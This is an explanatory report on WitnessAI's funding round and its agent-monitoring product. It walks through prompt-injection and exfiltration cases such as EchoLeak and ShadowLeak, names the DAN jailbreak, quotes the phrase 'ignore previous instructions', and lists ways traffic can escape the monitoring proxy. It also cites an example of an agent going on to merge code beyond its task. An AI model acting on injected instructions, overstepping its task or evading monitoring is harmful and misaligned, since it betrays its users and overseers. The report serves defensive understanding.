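# WitnessAI's $58 million funding round and its security product for AI agents

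## What AI agents do inside companies and how they can be misused

WitnessAI sells security software that monitors and controls how a business's employees and AI agents use AI models. On 13 January 2026 it announced $58 million in new funding, led by Sound Ventures, and new features for monitoring and protecting agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions such as reading files, sending messages or changing records. Companies connect agents to their email, code and customer databases so the agents can do useful work, but these connections also make mistakes more damaging and give attackers a way in.

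### From answering to acting

An AI agent carries out tasks itself, such as opening a calendar, creating a ticket or sending an email. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. When the chatbot suggests a list of steps, "you become its hands", as *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) puts it.

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a function in another system. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to review a proposed change to the company's code. The example adapts one from *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson's account of how the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare controls its own agents. The order of events follows OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*.

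1. The agent's software sends the model the engineer's instruction and a list of available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
2. The model replies with a tool call. It names a tool, `get_merge_request`, and says which code change to fetch.
3. The software runs that function against the system where the company keeps its code.
4. The software sends the result, here the text of the code change, back to the model together with the earlier conversation.
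5. The model writes its answer, or it issues another call, perhaps to post a comment on the change. The loop then runs again, for as many calls as the task takes.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding software turns that text into actions, so a company can check each tool call before it runs. But the software also feeds whatever the tool returns back to the model as text, alongside the engineer's own words, and this is where the agent is vulnerable.

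The loop also doesn't automatically stop once the agent has done what the person asked for. In the Cloudflare example, the agent, "trying to be helpful", goes on to call `merge_mr`, which would merge the change into the company's code. Merges at Cloudflare typically trigger deployment, so the company has disabled that tool for agents.

### One connection, many tools

Developers once had to write separate code to connect each AI application to each outside system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, replaces those one-off links with a common standard. The project that publishes MCP compares it to a USB-C port in its introduction to the standard.

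An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this standard. *The Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a white paper from Docker, which makes software for packaging programs, describes an adapter wrapped around an existing service. The adapter accepts the agent's request in the standard form and translates it into commands for the service. Despite the name "server", it can run on an employee's own laptop as well as on a remote machine.

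When an agent connects to a server, its software requests a list of the tools the server offers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which sets out the current specification, describes these tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and use them automatically, based on the user's prompt and the context. An employee who connects an agent to a server therefore gives the agent access to every tool on the list. On Cloudflare's server for GitLab, where the company keeps its code, the list includes tools for reading a proposed change, commenting on it and merging it.

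The list can also grow after an agent connects to the server. Microsoft, quoted by Docker, presents this as a benefit because agents automatically get new actions as the server's owner adds them. It also means that a security team's approval of a server doesn't settle what agents can do through it months later. Cloudflare's internal servers were all read-only at first, but then staff in engineering, sales and customer support asked for tools that could make changes.

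According to Docker, an agent that could connect to an MCP server in early 2025 could use any tool on it. Through MCP alone, a company with a server for personnel data could not let an HR agent look up salaries while hiding that tool from an engineering agent. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 allows, but does not require, a server to vary its list of tools according to the requester's permissions.

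The specification also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design of that step to application developers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson decided that Cloudflare could not rely on confirmation prompts in the agent's software, because they work differently across programs and users can turn them off.

### Whose permissions the agent has

An agent needs an account on a system to read a mailbox or close a ticket there. Cloudflare's agents use the employee's account. The employee signs in, and the agent then works with that person's permissions, so if Joe, the engineer in Cloudflare's example, cannot close a ticket, Joe's agent cannot close it either.

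The agent can do anything Joe can, and much faster. In the illustration, an agent with a slightly too broad instruction to tidy up closes thousands of bug tickets in an afternoon. Joe has several agents running, and it takes half an hour to find the one at fault. Undoing the changes is also awkward because Joe has been closing other tickets by hand, and the ticketing system records every change under the same name. The story is invented, but Cloudflare does use the arrangement it describes. Most employees hold permissions they rarely use. People normally limit the damage by working slowly and noticing when something looks odd, but an agent using an employee's login has neither safeguard.

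An agent with its own account can still be misused if the account has overly broad permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a scenario in which a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Because the agent acts under a valid identity, these actions look legitimate in the logs.

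### Injection, jailbreaks, leaks and shadow AI

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because language models have no separate channels for instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

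SQL injection, the older attack in that title, hides database commands in input such as a web form entry. Developers stop it by sending the user's input separately from the command, so the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the system. In one Australian Signals Directorate scenario that fits this description, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete files across the system, so it installs the patch and destroys the evidence in the logs.

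In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and needs no access to the AI system itself. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview. Emails, web pages and the results of tool calls can all carry such instructions, so an agent that reads more sources is exposed to more potential attackers.

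A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its own rules. The best-known example is "DAN", a role-play that got ChatGPT to answer as a character free of its content filters. The term is used loosely, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) counts DAN as a form of prompt injection. The distinction is still useful to a company because a jailbreak undoes restrictions that the model's developer built in, whereas an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, that serves the wrong person.

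Data leakage, in which confidential information reaches people or systems that should not have it, can happen without an attacker. An agent looking into a complaint might include a customer's name and account details in a query to an outside search tool. The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before calling it, partly to catch such accidents.

Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. For example, a developer might download an MCP server from the internet to link a coding assistant to a company database without telling anyone. This is risky because installing the server means running a stranger's code on a work machine, and attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones. Docker recommends an allow list, which blocks any server that hasn't been approved, but this is only useful if the company can find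 out what its staff have installed.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

The best-documented case of indirect injection in an office product is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other workplace programs. The security company Aim Security found the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak.

An outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email that contained instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business correspondence. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot pulled in the email as background, the hidden instructions led it to collect confidential material and include it in its answer in a way that made the employee's own software send the material to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral write that this would have looked like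 a broken link or image on the screen.

The attacker could reach anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf, including emails, spreadsheets, chats and internal files. The attacker had no account at the company but inherited the employee's permissions through the assistant. Copilot could not send email by itself, but its ability to search and answer was enough for the attack to work. The programmer and writer Simon Willison calls the general pattern the "lethal trifecta". He expects the same kind of theft wherever a system has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out (Willison, 2025).

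*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft made it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The changes included removing certain kinds of links and embedded images from incoming outside content. The details became public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the wait was "on the (very) high side" and said this was partly because the problem was new.

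Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and there is no public evidence of a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a live AI product, which is too strong for a demonstration by researchers. Willison had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings are based on the fact that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user.

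The repair blocked one route of attack but did not fix the underlying weakness, which Gruss described as agents handling trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'". In June 2026, The Next Web reported another chain of Copilot bugs, SearchLeak, which could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after a single click.

### Why firewalls and keyword filters can miss this

A basic firewall allows or blocks network traffic based on its source and destination. An agent reading a code change and an agent merging one may send their requests to the same address over the same connection, with only the content differing. Until this year, a gateway in front of a remote MCP server had to inspect the contents of each message to see what it was for, a technique called deep packet inspection. The July 2026 version of MCP puts some of this information in the header, the part that network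 equipment reads most easily. In the sample request published by Model Context Protocol (2026), the header shows that the message is a tool call and includes the tool's name.

That helps a company block a particular tool. It is much less useful for judging whether a permitted call is sensible, because most details of the call stay in the body of the message. Server developers can copy some of them into the header, but the specification advises against doing so with passwords or personal data, since any equipment along the way could read them. And when the MCP server runs on the employee's laptop, the exchange between agent and server may never cross the company network.

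Lists of trusted destinations can also miss attacks that use those destinations. Microsoft had restricted which web domains Copilot's answers could load content from, but EchoLeak got around this by sending the data through an approved Microsoft service. SearchLeak began with a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag.

Sometimes the stolen data never passes through the company's equipment. In 2025 researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a Gmail account. A crafted email could make the agent send out the inbox's contents from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the browser or monitoring software on the user's computer. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, and there is no sign that anyone used it against real victims.

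A keyword filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but as David C points out, there are endless ways to word the same request. More sophisticated filters can also fail, as when the EchoLeak email got past a Microsoft classifier trained to catch prompt injections. David C also advises keeping fuller records, potentially including everything the model reads and writes and every tool call it makes. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first visible sign of an attack.

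## The funding round: who invested, why, and what was not disclosed

Rick Caccia, WitnessAI's co-founder and chief executive, traces the company's origin to the weakness of keyword filters. In Pulse 2.0's *WitnessAI*, an interview published after the January 2026 round, he says the security chiefs he talked to in earlier jobs had no tool for handling free-flowing conversations with AI models. Many of them were delaying AI projects or blocking AI tools altogether. Caccia has worked in the security industry for more than two decades, in product and marketing jobs at ArcSight, Palo Alto Networks, Google and Symantec.

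### From incubation to $85.5 million

The venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures founded WitnessAI in 2023 and handpicked its founders to work on a problem the firm had already spotted, according to SiliconANGLE's *WitnessAI unveils AI safety platform after securing $27.5M in venture capital* (2024). Ballistic also incubated the company, supporting it before it had a product to sell.

Ballistic still has a strong position. WitnessAI's "about" page, *AI Is Changing Everything. We're Making Sure It's Safe*, lists four directors, two of whom, Barmak Meftah and Roger Thornton, are Ballistic partners. Both helped build AlienVault, an earlier security company where WitnessAI's head of engineering, Alex Waterman, used to run product management.

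WitnessAI announced its first outside money on 21 May 2024, a $27.5 million Series A co-led by Ballistic and GV, the venture firm formerly called Google Ventures. A Series A is usually a company's first large sale of shares to professional investors. WitnessAI said it had more than 20 "design partners", companies that try an early version of a product and help shape it, and expected its first deployments that June. It planned to spend the money on guardrails and on a sales and support organisation.

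The $58 million round came 20 months later and was about twice as large. The two rounds total $85.5 million, which matches the "over $85 million" in SecurityWeek's *WitnessAI Raises $58 Million for AI Security Platform*. The funding directory StartupIntros (2026) lists $90 million across three rounds. Ballistic's investment during the incubation might explain the difference, but WitnessAI's announcements don't give the amount.

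WitnessAI calls the January round "strategic funding" and doesn't give it a letter. Startups normally letter their rounds in order, and the only earlier round mentioned in SiliconANGLE's *After raising $59M, WitnessAI debuts Agentic Security* (2026) is a Series A, which would make January's a Series B. (The headline figure looks like a mistake, since the article itself gives $58 million.) YesPress' *WitnessAI* also labels it a Series B, but Raising.fi's *WitnessAI* lists it as "Strategic", VCBacked's *WitnessAI* as "Series Unknown", and StartupIntros as "Venture Round".

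None of these directories describes the deal reliably. Raising.fi and VCBacked both omit the Series A and give $58 million as the total raised, while StartupIntros lists Ashton Kutcher as the lead investor rather than his firm. "Series B" reasonably describes where the round falls in the company's history, but it doesn't specify the price or terms of the shares.

### The investors and their reasons

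Sound Ventures led the round. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and often puts in the most money, though WitnessAI did not disclose how much any investor contributed. Kutcher, the actor who is a general partner at Sound, said in WitnessAI's funding announcement (2026) that the main barrier to AI in large companies "isn't tech debt; it's tech doubt". Tech debt is the extra work that builds up from old or hastily built software. In his view, companies could adopt AI but don't trust it, and WitnessAI has shown it can reassure them.

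Sound has another reason to want that reassurance, because it was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the models that nervous security teams block. Caccia told Pulse 2.0 that a large customer turned off its firewall rules against AI once WitnessAI was running. Each such customer is also a potential buyer of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Fin Capital, a venture firm specialising in financial technology, invested through the SMBC Fin Atlas Beyond Fund. The firm's managing partner, Logan Allin, described the fund as part of the corporate venture strategy of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui (SMBC). In the Pulse 2.0 interview, Caccia called Fin Capital the bank's "VC arm", which is imprecise. Allin expects WitnessAI to become the leading supplier of AI security to banks, wealth managers and insurers. Keiji Matsunaga, who manages SMBC's digital strategy department, said that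 AI in finance needs the highest standards of security and accountability, but neither he nor Allin said that the bank uses the product.

Qualcomm Ventures and Samsung Ventures, the investment arms of a chip designer and a phone maker, gave reasons for investing that related to AI that runs on devices. Besides WitnessAI and the press, Samsung Ventures' law firm, Foley & Lardner, also reported its participation, in a notice titled *Foley Represents Samsung Ventures as Investor in $58M Funding Round for WitnessAI*.

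The announcement quotes every investor it names except Forgepoint Capital Partners. Forgepoint's *Portfolio Catalog* (2024) describes a firm with more than $1 billion under management that backs cybersecurity, AI and infrastructure software. WitnessAI is a normal investment for the firm, but Forgepoint's specific reason for investing isn't public.

Silver Buckshot Ventures, the fund of the cybersecurity journalist Nicole Perlroth, does not appear in the press release. Caccia (2026), in *WitnessAI Raises $58M to Help Enterprises Move Faster With AI*, counted it among the round's "angels", individuals or small funds that usually invest modest sums. Perlroth said in Axios' *WitnessAI nabs $58M to secure enterprise AI* that she invested because, without safe ways to use AI and agents, she expects "data loss and manipulation on a scale we've never seen".

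These statements are marketing, and Caccia repeats Kutcher's line about debt and doubt almost word for word in his Pulse 2.0 interview. They show how the investors want others to see the deal, but they are weak evidence about the product because none of the investors described a test of it or compared it with a competitor.

It is also unclear whether the two earlier backers bought more shares. Caccia wrote that the new investors "join our existing investors Google Ventures and Ballistic Ventures", which could mean that GV and Ballistic invested again or that they still own their stakes. Existing investors know a company's finances well, so a decision to buy more would be a good sign. The earlier backers' influence on the board is clearer. Karim Faris of GV is the third of the four listed directors, and the fourth is Paul Nakasone, the former head of the US National Security Agency, who also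 sits on OpenAI's board. The list includes nobody from the new investors.

### Why chip and phone makers want AI security

A strategic investor is a company, or its investment arm, that wants more than a financial return. It might buy the startup's product, sell it to customers or build it into its own goods. Its engineers can tell the startup what hardware is coming, and a well-known investor helps the startup get meetings with large buyers. But the investor's competitors may be reluctant to buy from the startup, and the investor can lose interest when its plans change.

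Qualcomm and Samsung are strategic investors in this round, as is SMBC through Fin Capital's fund. The lead investor, Sound, is an ordinary venture firm, so "strategic funding" describes only some of the money.

Most office AI runs in the cloud, so employees' prompts and the answers travel over the network. A phone or laptop with a suitable chip can instead run a smaller model itself, which works offline and keeps the text on the device. A company that checks prompts as they cross its network would not see the ones sent to that model.

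In a statement attributed only to a vice president, Samsung Ventures said that as AI models move onto devices, security teams will need controls there as well as on desktops and servers. Tushar Gupta, the head of Qualcomm Ventures in North America, called the future of AI "hybrid", split between the cloud and the "edge", meaning devices near the user. Samsung and Qualcomm both promote AI features to sell new hardware. If corporate security teams can't supervise those features, they may switch them off on work phones. Neither investor mentioned this risk, but it would give both a commercial reason to support a company like WitnessAI.

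WitnessAI could use help from Samsung and Qualcomm. Since 2024 it has advertised that customers needn't install anything on employees' devices. But monitoring a model that runs entirely inside a phone would probably require software on that phone, and the two companies control much of the technology where such software would have to run. The funding announcement mentions no joint product and no promise by either company to buy or distribute WitnessAI's software. Hardware companies are also backing WitnessAI's rival Zenity, whose investors include Intel Capital, LG Technology Ventures and Hitachi Ventures, according to the law firm Fenwick.

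### What "over 500%" growth means

WitnessAI said its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had grown by more than 500% in 12 months, to more than six times its starting level.

The starting amount is missing, and everything depends on it. Take two invented cases:

| ARR at the start | ARR after 500% growth | $58 million as a multiple of the later ARR |
|---|---|---|
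| $400,000 | $2.4 million | about 24 |
| $5 million | $30 million | about 1.9 |

Both companies could truthfully announce 500% growth. The first could have reached that by signing two contracts worth $1 million a year each. The second would have needed $25 million in new subscriptions, which would be much stronger evidence of demand.

The dates suggest that WitnessAI's starting figure was low. The 12 months began around January 2025, about seven months after the company expected its first deployments. Large companies often take months to choose and install security software, so WitnessAI had had little time to build up sales. The growth could still be real, but fast percentage growth is easier from a small base.

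ARR projects a company's current subscriptions over a year, so it differs from the revenue in the company's accounts. Accounting rules don't define what counts toward it, and some companies include signed contracts for products that customers have not yet started using. WitnessAI did not explain how it calculated ARR.

The company also said it had increased its staff fivefold. If both figures are right, ARR per employee rose by at least a fifth, since six divided by five is 1.2. That is a modest gain compared with the headline number, and payroll is usually among a software startup's largest costs. We can't tell from these ratios whether WitnessAI was close to covering its costs. Caccia gave the same two figures in his later interview, again for "the past 12 months", so he was probably repeating them, not reporting a second year of growth.

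### Customers, mostly without names

According to the funding announcement, WitnessAI's customers include the largest listed companies in industries such as financial services, utilities, airlines, carmaking, retail and telecoms. It didn't name them. Caccia later mentioned a top-five bank, a top-five airline and a top-five telecoms company, and said the product covered more than 350,000 employees.

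Companies often ask security suppliers not to name them as customers, because a public list of defences helps attackers. Outsiders then can't ask the customers whether the product works or how widely they use it. A "customer" could be a bank that uses the product for every employee or for only one department.

In April 2026 the company published more detailed but still anonymous testimonials. One of them, *Top 5 Global Telecom Deploys AI Security to 150,000+ Employees* (2026), describes a network operator with three subsidiaries, whose security team had refused to approve AI tools until it could see how staff would use them. According to the headline, the deployment took under ten days. Caccia told Pulse 2.0 about a global customer with 150,000 employees that was running in three days. These may be the same company, and the three-day figure may cover only the first stage.

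If the telecoms company's 150,000 employees are part of the 350,000 total, that one customer accounts for about 43% of the people the product covers, and losing its contract would hurt WitnessAI. A share that large would also mean that the "hundreds of thousands" of employees cited in the funding announcement could come from a handful of customers.

In the headline of *Top 5 Global Airline Secures AI Rollout Across Six Continents* (2026), WitnessAI says its product blocked "$300K in Prompt Injection Attacks". Blocked attacks cause no losses, so this figure must rest on an estimate of the losses they would have caused. In a third testimonial, WitnessAI (2026) describes a wealth manager with over 35 million client accounts, which indicates the customer's size but not how many of its staff use the product.

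WitnessAI has named at least two customers, InComm Payments and NTT DATA Japan. In a case study on WitnessAI's website, InComm's chief information security officer says the company's compliance and privacy teams now have "total visibility". NTT DATA Japan, an IT services company, uses the product internally and also resells it, which gives the company a reason to praise it. YesPress also names the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom as a customer, but gives no source.

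### The missing numbers

Neither the announcement nor the coverage by Axios, SecurityWeek and SiliconANGLE includes a valuation, the price that the investors put on the whole company. The valuation can't be calculated from the size of the round without knowing what share of the company the investors received. A 10% stake for $58 million would value WitnessAI at $580 million after the deal, while a 25% stake would value it at $232 million.

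WitnessAI also did not disclose its revenue, its losses, its number of customers or the share who renew. It did not say whether all of the $58 million went to the company. In some rounds, investors use part of the money to buy shares from founders or early employees, and the company can't spend that part on engineers or sales offices.

Private companies rarely publish such details, so their absence isn't a sign of trouble. At least six firms invested, presumably after seeing the accounts, as is normal, which is some evidence that the business was real and growing. But venture investors expect many of their companies to fail and make their money on the few that do extremely well, so their investment is a poor guide for a customer who needs the supplier to be around in five years.

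### How WitnessAI has used the money

WitnessAI said it would spend the money on product expansion and "global go-to-market", which covers sales, marketing and partnerships. Caccia told Axios he was interested in expanding abroad and might do distribution deals with internet providers and with managed service providers, which run IT or security for other companies.

A startup that sells to one large company at a time needs many salespeople and, in a new country, local staff who speak the language. A service provider already has customers, and one agreement with it can give the startup access to hundreds of them. Internet providers also carry the traffic that a network-based product needs to inspect. In return, the startup gives up part of the price and some direct contact with its users. WitnessAI had already tried this approach in 2025 with TENEX.AI, a security company that agreed to run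 the product for clients and help them set policies.

The clearest result since the round is in Japan, where NTT DATA Japan is to resell WitnessAI's software as part of a consulting service called "Responsible and Secure AI". WitnessAI (2026) announced the deal on 14 April 2026. NTT DATA and its sister companies in Japan had already installed the product for their own staff. WitnessAI also said its software could handle conversations and custom policies in Japanese, which a filter built mainly for English might not do well. SMBC could be a useful connection in that market, but the announcement does not mention the bank, and there is no public evidence that it helped arrange the deal.

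Caccia told Pulse 2.0 that the company had also expanded into the UK, but did not say how many staff or customers it had there. Its offices in Silicon Valley and Atlanta are growing.

WitnessAI released Agentic Control on 17 June, which lets a company set one list of approved MCP servers and tools for all its agents (WitnessAI, 2026). The release covers programming tools, chat applications and agents in the cloud. It does not mention models that run on phones, the area that drew Samsung and Qualcomm.

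These steps match the plan from January, although some of the work must have begun before the money arrived. WitnessAI has not published what it spent on any of them. By December 2026, no deal with an internet provider, further funding round or sale of the company had become public.

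## How the product finds agents and the tools they use

WitnessAI can monitor an agent only if the agent's traffic passes through WitnessAI's servers. Customers change settings on their network equipment or employees' devices to route messages to AI services through a WitnessAI proxy, a server between the user and the service where software can read, record and filter whatever passes through.

### The route of one message

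WitnessAI's setup guide *Netskope SWG* describes what happens to a question an employee types into ChatGPT when their company uses Netskope, a cloud service that filters its customers' web traffic.

1. Netskope's program on the laptop sends the message through a tunnel to Netskope's gateway.
2. The gateway checks the destination against a list of AI addresses that WitnessAI supplies.
3. If the address is on the list, the gateway decrypts the message, adds the employee's user name to the header and forwards it to WitnessAI's proxy.
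4. The proxy applies the company's rules, which may block the message.

If the message gets through, the proxy passes it on to ChatGPT. The answer comes back through the proxy too, so WitnessAI can log both.

A browser normally encrypts everything it sends to ChatGPT, so equipment along the way can read the address but not the question. To read the question, the gateway ends the employee's encrypted connection, reads the contents and opens a new encrypted connection to send them on. The browser accepts this because the company has set its laptops to trust the gateway's certificates, the digital files that websites use to prove their identity. The gateway has to trust WitnessAI's proxy in the same way, so the customer uploads a WitnessAI root certificate to the gateway. Customers can supply their own root certificate instead, but WitnessAI's guide for a rival gateway, *Zscaler Internet Access*,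 recommends creating one just for this purpose.

The gateway forwards traffic to the proxy only for addresses on the list, so the list determines what WitnessAI can read. Palo Alto Networks' equipment checks for a new version every five minutes, according to WitnessAI's *Prisma Access*, so customers can start monitoring a new AI service soon after WitnessAI adds it. Zscaler customers also get a second list, for finding shadow AI. For addresses on that list, the gateway sends WitnessAI a log of who visited, when, and how much data went each way. The log can show that someone in accounting uses an unfamiliar chatbot, but not what they typed.

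Customers with a Palo Alto firewall in the office can instead redirect the lookup that turns a website's name into a numerical address, so that the laptop receives the address of WitnessAI's proxy. WitnessAI's *Palo Alto Networks NGFW Configuration* also tells customers to block QUIC, a protocol whose traffic firewalls have trouble inspecting.

Two settings in these guides can let traffic go uninspected. Some companies exempt Microsoft's websites from decryption, and WitnessAI warns that the forwarding rules won't work for exempted sites, so Copilot conversations could bypass the proxy. Customers who follow the Zscaler guide also turn off an option called "Fail Close". With that option off, a gateway normally sends traffic straight to its destination when the next proxy is down. Employees can then keep working during an outage at WitnessAI, but nobody inspects what they send.

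### Devices outside the company network

When an employee works from home, their device's traffic may not go through the company's gateway. For these devices, WitnessAI offers Witness Anywhere, a set of scripts that change the device's settings. The main one is the PAC file, a short piece of code that determines whether a browser uses a proxy for each website, as Cloudflare's *Determine when to use PAC files* explains. Witness Anywhere covers more than 4,000 AI application addresses, according to WitnessAI's *Witness Anywhere Overview*.

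Some programs don't follow the file. WitnessAI's *Witness Anywhere with Stunnel* lists the personal version of Microsoft's Copilot app on Windows, and Safari and Microsoft Office on Macs. Their traffic either fails to connect or bypasses the proxy. WitnessAI handles these apps with Stunnel, a small program on the laptop that sends their traffic to the proxy through an encrypted tunnel. On Windows, Stunnel at first carried only Copilot's traffic, but in March WitnessAI (2026) added an option to send all AI traffic through it, to address "coverage gaps" for some Windows customers.

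One of WitnessAI's main selling points, stated on the home page of its documentation, is that "No agents are installed on user devices", where "agents" has the older sense of monitoring programs. That is accurate for a customer whose existing gateway handles everything, although the gateway may have its own program on the laptop. It is less clearly true for customers who use Stunnel, which starts automatically and runs in the background. The March release notes also mention a fault in "the WitnessAI device agent" that disrupted VPN and device-management connections on some Windows machines.

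WitnessAI warns that users who can change their proxy settings may be able to bypass enforcement. It recommends locking the settings with device-management software, restricting administrator rights and checking for changes. Software developers could be a particular problem, since many have administrator rights on their machines and are among the employees most likely to run agents. Other security products that edit the same settings can also interfere. On Windows, registration fails if the user is signed in with a personal account.

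### Telling an agent from a chat

A chat and an agent session can go to the same address at the same AI company, so WitnessAI has to look at the contents to tell them apart. Dan Graves, the company's chief product officer, writes in *Introducing WitnessAI Agentic Security* (2026) that the product looks for "tool advertisements", the lists of tools that an agent's software sends to the model. By June, WitnessAI (2026) was describing the product as identifying an agent when its software either advertises tools to the model or calls an external MCP server.

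This test detects what a session could do. If a developer asks a coding assistant what an error message means, and the assistant's software offers the model tools for reading files and running commands, the session counts as agentic even if the model answers without using them. A company that wants to know what its agents did has to look at the tool calls.

Reading the traffic to the model also lets WitnessAI find tools it can't observe directly. If an MCP server runs on an employee's laptop but the model runs in the cloud, the tool's description and output still have to reach the model, so a proxy on that route can capture both. The proxy can't show what else the server's code does on the laptop, such as sending files to a third party.

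The reverse problem arises when the AI company connects to the tools itself. OpenAI lets developers add a remote MCP server to an agent. OpenAI's service then contacts the server and exchanges calls and results with it directly. Those exchanges don't need to cross the customer's network, so a proxy there could learn about them only from what OpenAI sends back.

### What WitnessAI records about a server

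The fullest public account of the agent features is a page from the user guide, WitnessAI's *Agents*, preserved in a copy from 21 March 2026 on a website that isn't WitnessAI's own. For each MCP server the product discovers, it records:

- the hostname and IP address
- the server's name and version
- the vendor
- the tools it offers and what they can do
- how often agents connect to it and how they use it
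- the fingerprint of its TLS certificate

A certificate fingerprint is a short code computed from the certificate a server presents when it opens an encrypted connection. If an attacker sets up an imitation server under a familiar name, its certificate will have a different fingerprint. But a legitimate server's fingerprint also changes when its owner replaces the certificate, and a matching fingerprint doesn't mean the server's tools are unchanged.

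A security team can compare an old list of the agents' tools with a new one to see what has changed. Graves writes that the product tracks tool calls and server settings over time. It also puts each server in a category such as "Software Development" or "Data Access", which helps a reviewer who doesn't know the server.

The user guide divides servers into remote ones on the public internet and private ones that the customer runs on its own infrastructure or in the cloud. Neither category clearly covers a server on an employee's laptop, and such a server may have no hostname or certificate to record. But the guide mentions "OS-level tool access", so WitnessAI may still record the use of such tools from traffic to the model.

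A scanner can also find local servers by reading the configuration files on the laptop, where an AI application lists the servers it connects to. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, describes scanners that do this and check the tools' descriptions for malicious instructions. Reading the files can reveal a server before anyone has used it, but it requires access to the device, which WitnessAI's network approach is meant to avoid.

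A console shows the security team the number of agents, servers and tool calls, the volume of data transferred, and a map linking departments to the agents they use and the servers those agents contact. The team can also open an agent's history, which WitnessAI links to a named employee.

### Plug-in agents in AI apps

The user guide describes three types of agent, and how much WitnessAI can see depends mainly on where each one runs.

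Plug-in agents run on the employee's device, in a browser or a desktop program. WitnessAI's examples are Claude, the programming tool Cursor, and ChatGPT with plug-ins. These agents connect directly to the model provider and can use remote tools, such as Slack or GitHub, and local ones, such as the laptop's files and command line.

A network observer who can decrypt the traffic sees this type best. The employee's instruction, the list of tools, the model's tool calls and the results can all pass between the laptop and the model provider, where a proxy can read them.

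But WitnessAI's software also has to interpret the format each app uses. On 5 March 2026, WitnessAI announced in its documentation "full support" for Claude on the desktop, in the browser and in VS Code, a popular program for writing code. Twelve days later, it said it could capture tool calls from the Claude Code extension in VS Code when the extension used MCP tools such as Slack. Until then, the console had shown only the main conversation, so a security team could have read a developer's instructions to Claude without seeing the calls Claude made to Slack.

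The product had a similar gap in its coverage of OpenAI's Responses API, a newer way for developers' software to reach OpenAI's models. On 19 March, WitnessAI (2026) added support for capturing the API's traffic, but only for customers who asked for it.

### Agents built into business software

Microsoft's Copilot agents and Salesforce's Agentforce run inside the vendor's systems. If an employee asks one to find overdue accounts and draft reminders, the request and the answer cross the company's network, but the agent can search the customer records and choose its next steps entirely on the vendor's servers.

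WitnessAI acknowledges that these agents operate "with limited visibility from network inspection". An agent that starts work on a schedule, or when a new record appears, may involve no employee request to intercept. Such agents usually require little or no programming, so people outside the IT department can build them without telling anyone. WitnessAI's *Discovery Overview*, from the same documentation, promises visibility into "embedded SaaS agents" (SaaS is software that a vendor runs for its customers over the internet) but doesn't mention this limit.

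Some competitors find agents through the platforms where companies build them. Lakera's *Agent Discovery* describes a product that connects to platforms including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and Amazon Bedrock, and lists the agents, their tools and their owners. The product can find an agent that has never sent anything across the company's network, but it works only for supported platforms, and Lakera scans some of them just once a day or once a week. WitnessAI says it also connects to "application APIs", the interfaces through which programs exchange data, but its agent guide doesn't describe using them to list agents inside Copilot or Agentforce.

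### Custom agents

A company's engineers can also build their own agents with toolkits such as LangChain and run them on a laptop, in the company's data centre or on a cloud service such as Amazon's or Microsoft's.

If the agent runs on a laptop, WitnessAI can treat it much like a plug-in agent, as long as its traffic reaches the proxy. It may not, because many command-line programs ignore PAC files. An agent on a rented cloud server is harder to find because its messages to the model leave from the cloud provider's network without passing through the office firewall or any employee's device. The company has to route that traffic through the proxy separately.

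Engineers can also have an agent's software send prompts and answers to WitnessAI for scanning. This works wherever the agent runs, but it requires the engineers' cooperation and won't find an agent that a team has built without telling the security department. WitnessAI said in June that it could find custom agents in the public cloud, but didn't explain how it finds those whose traffic takes another route.

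According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, a detector on an employee's computer can't find agents that run entirely in the cloud or inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one). A company that wants to find all its agents will probably need several methods.

### What encrypted traffic reveals by itself

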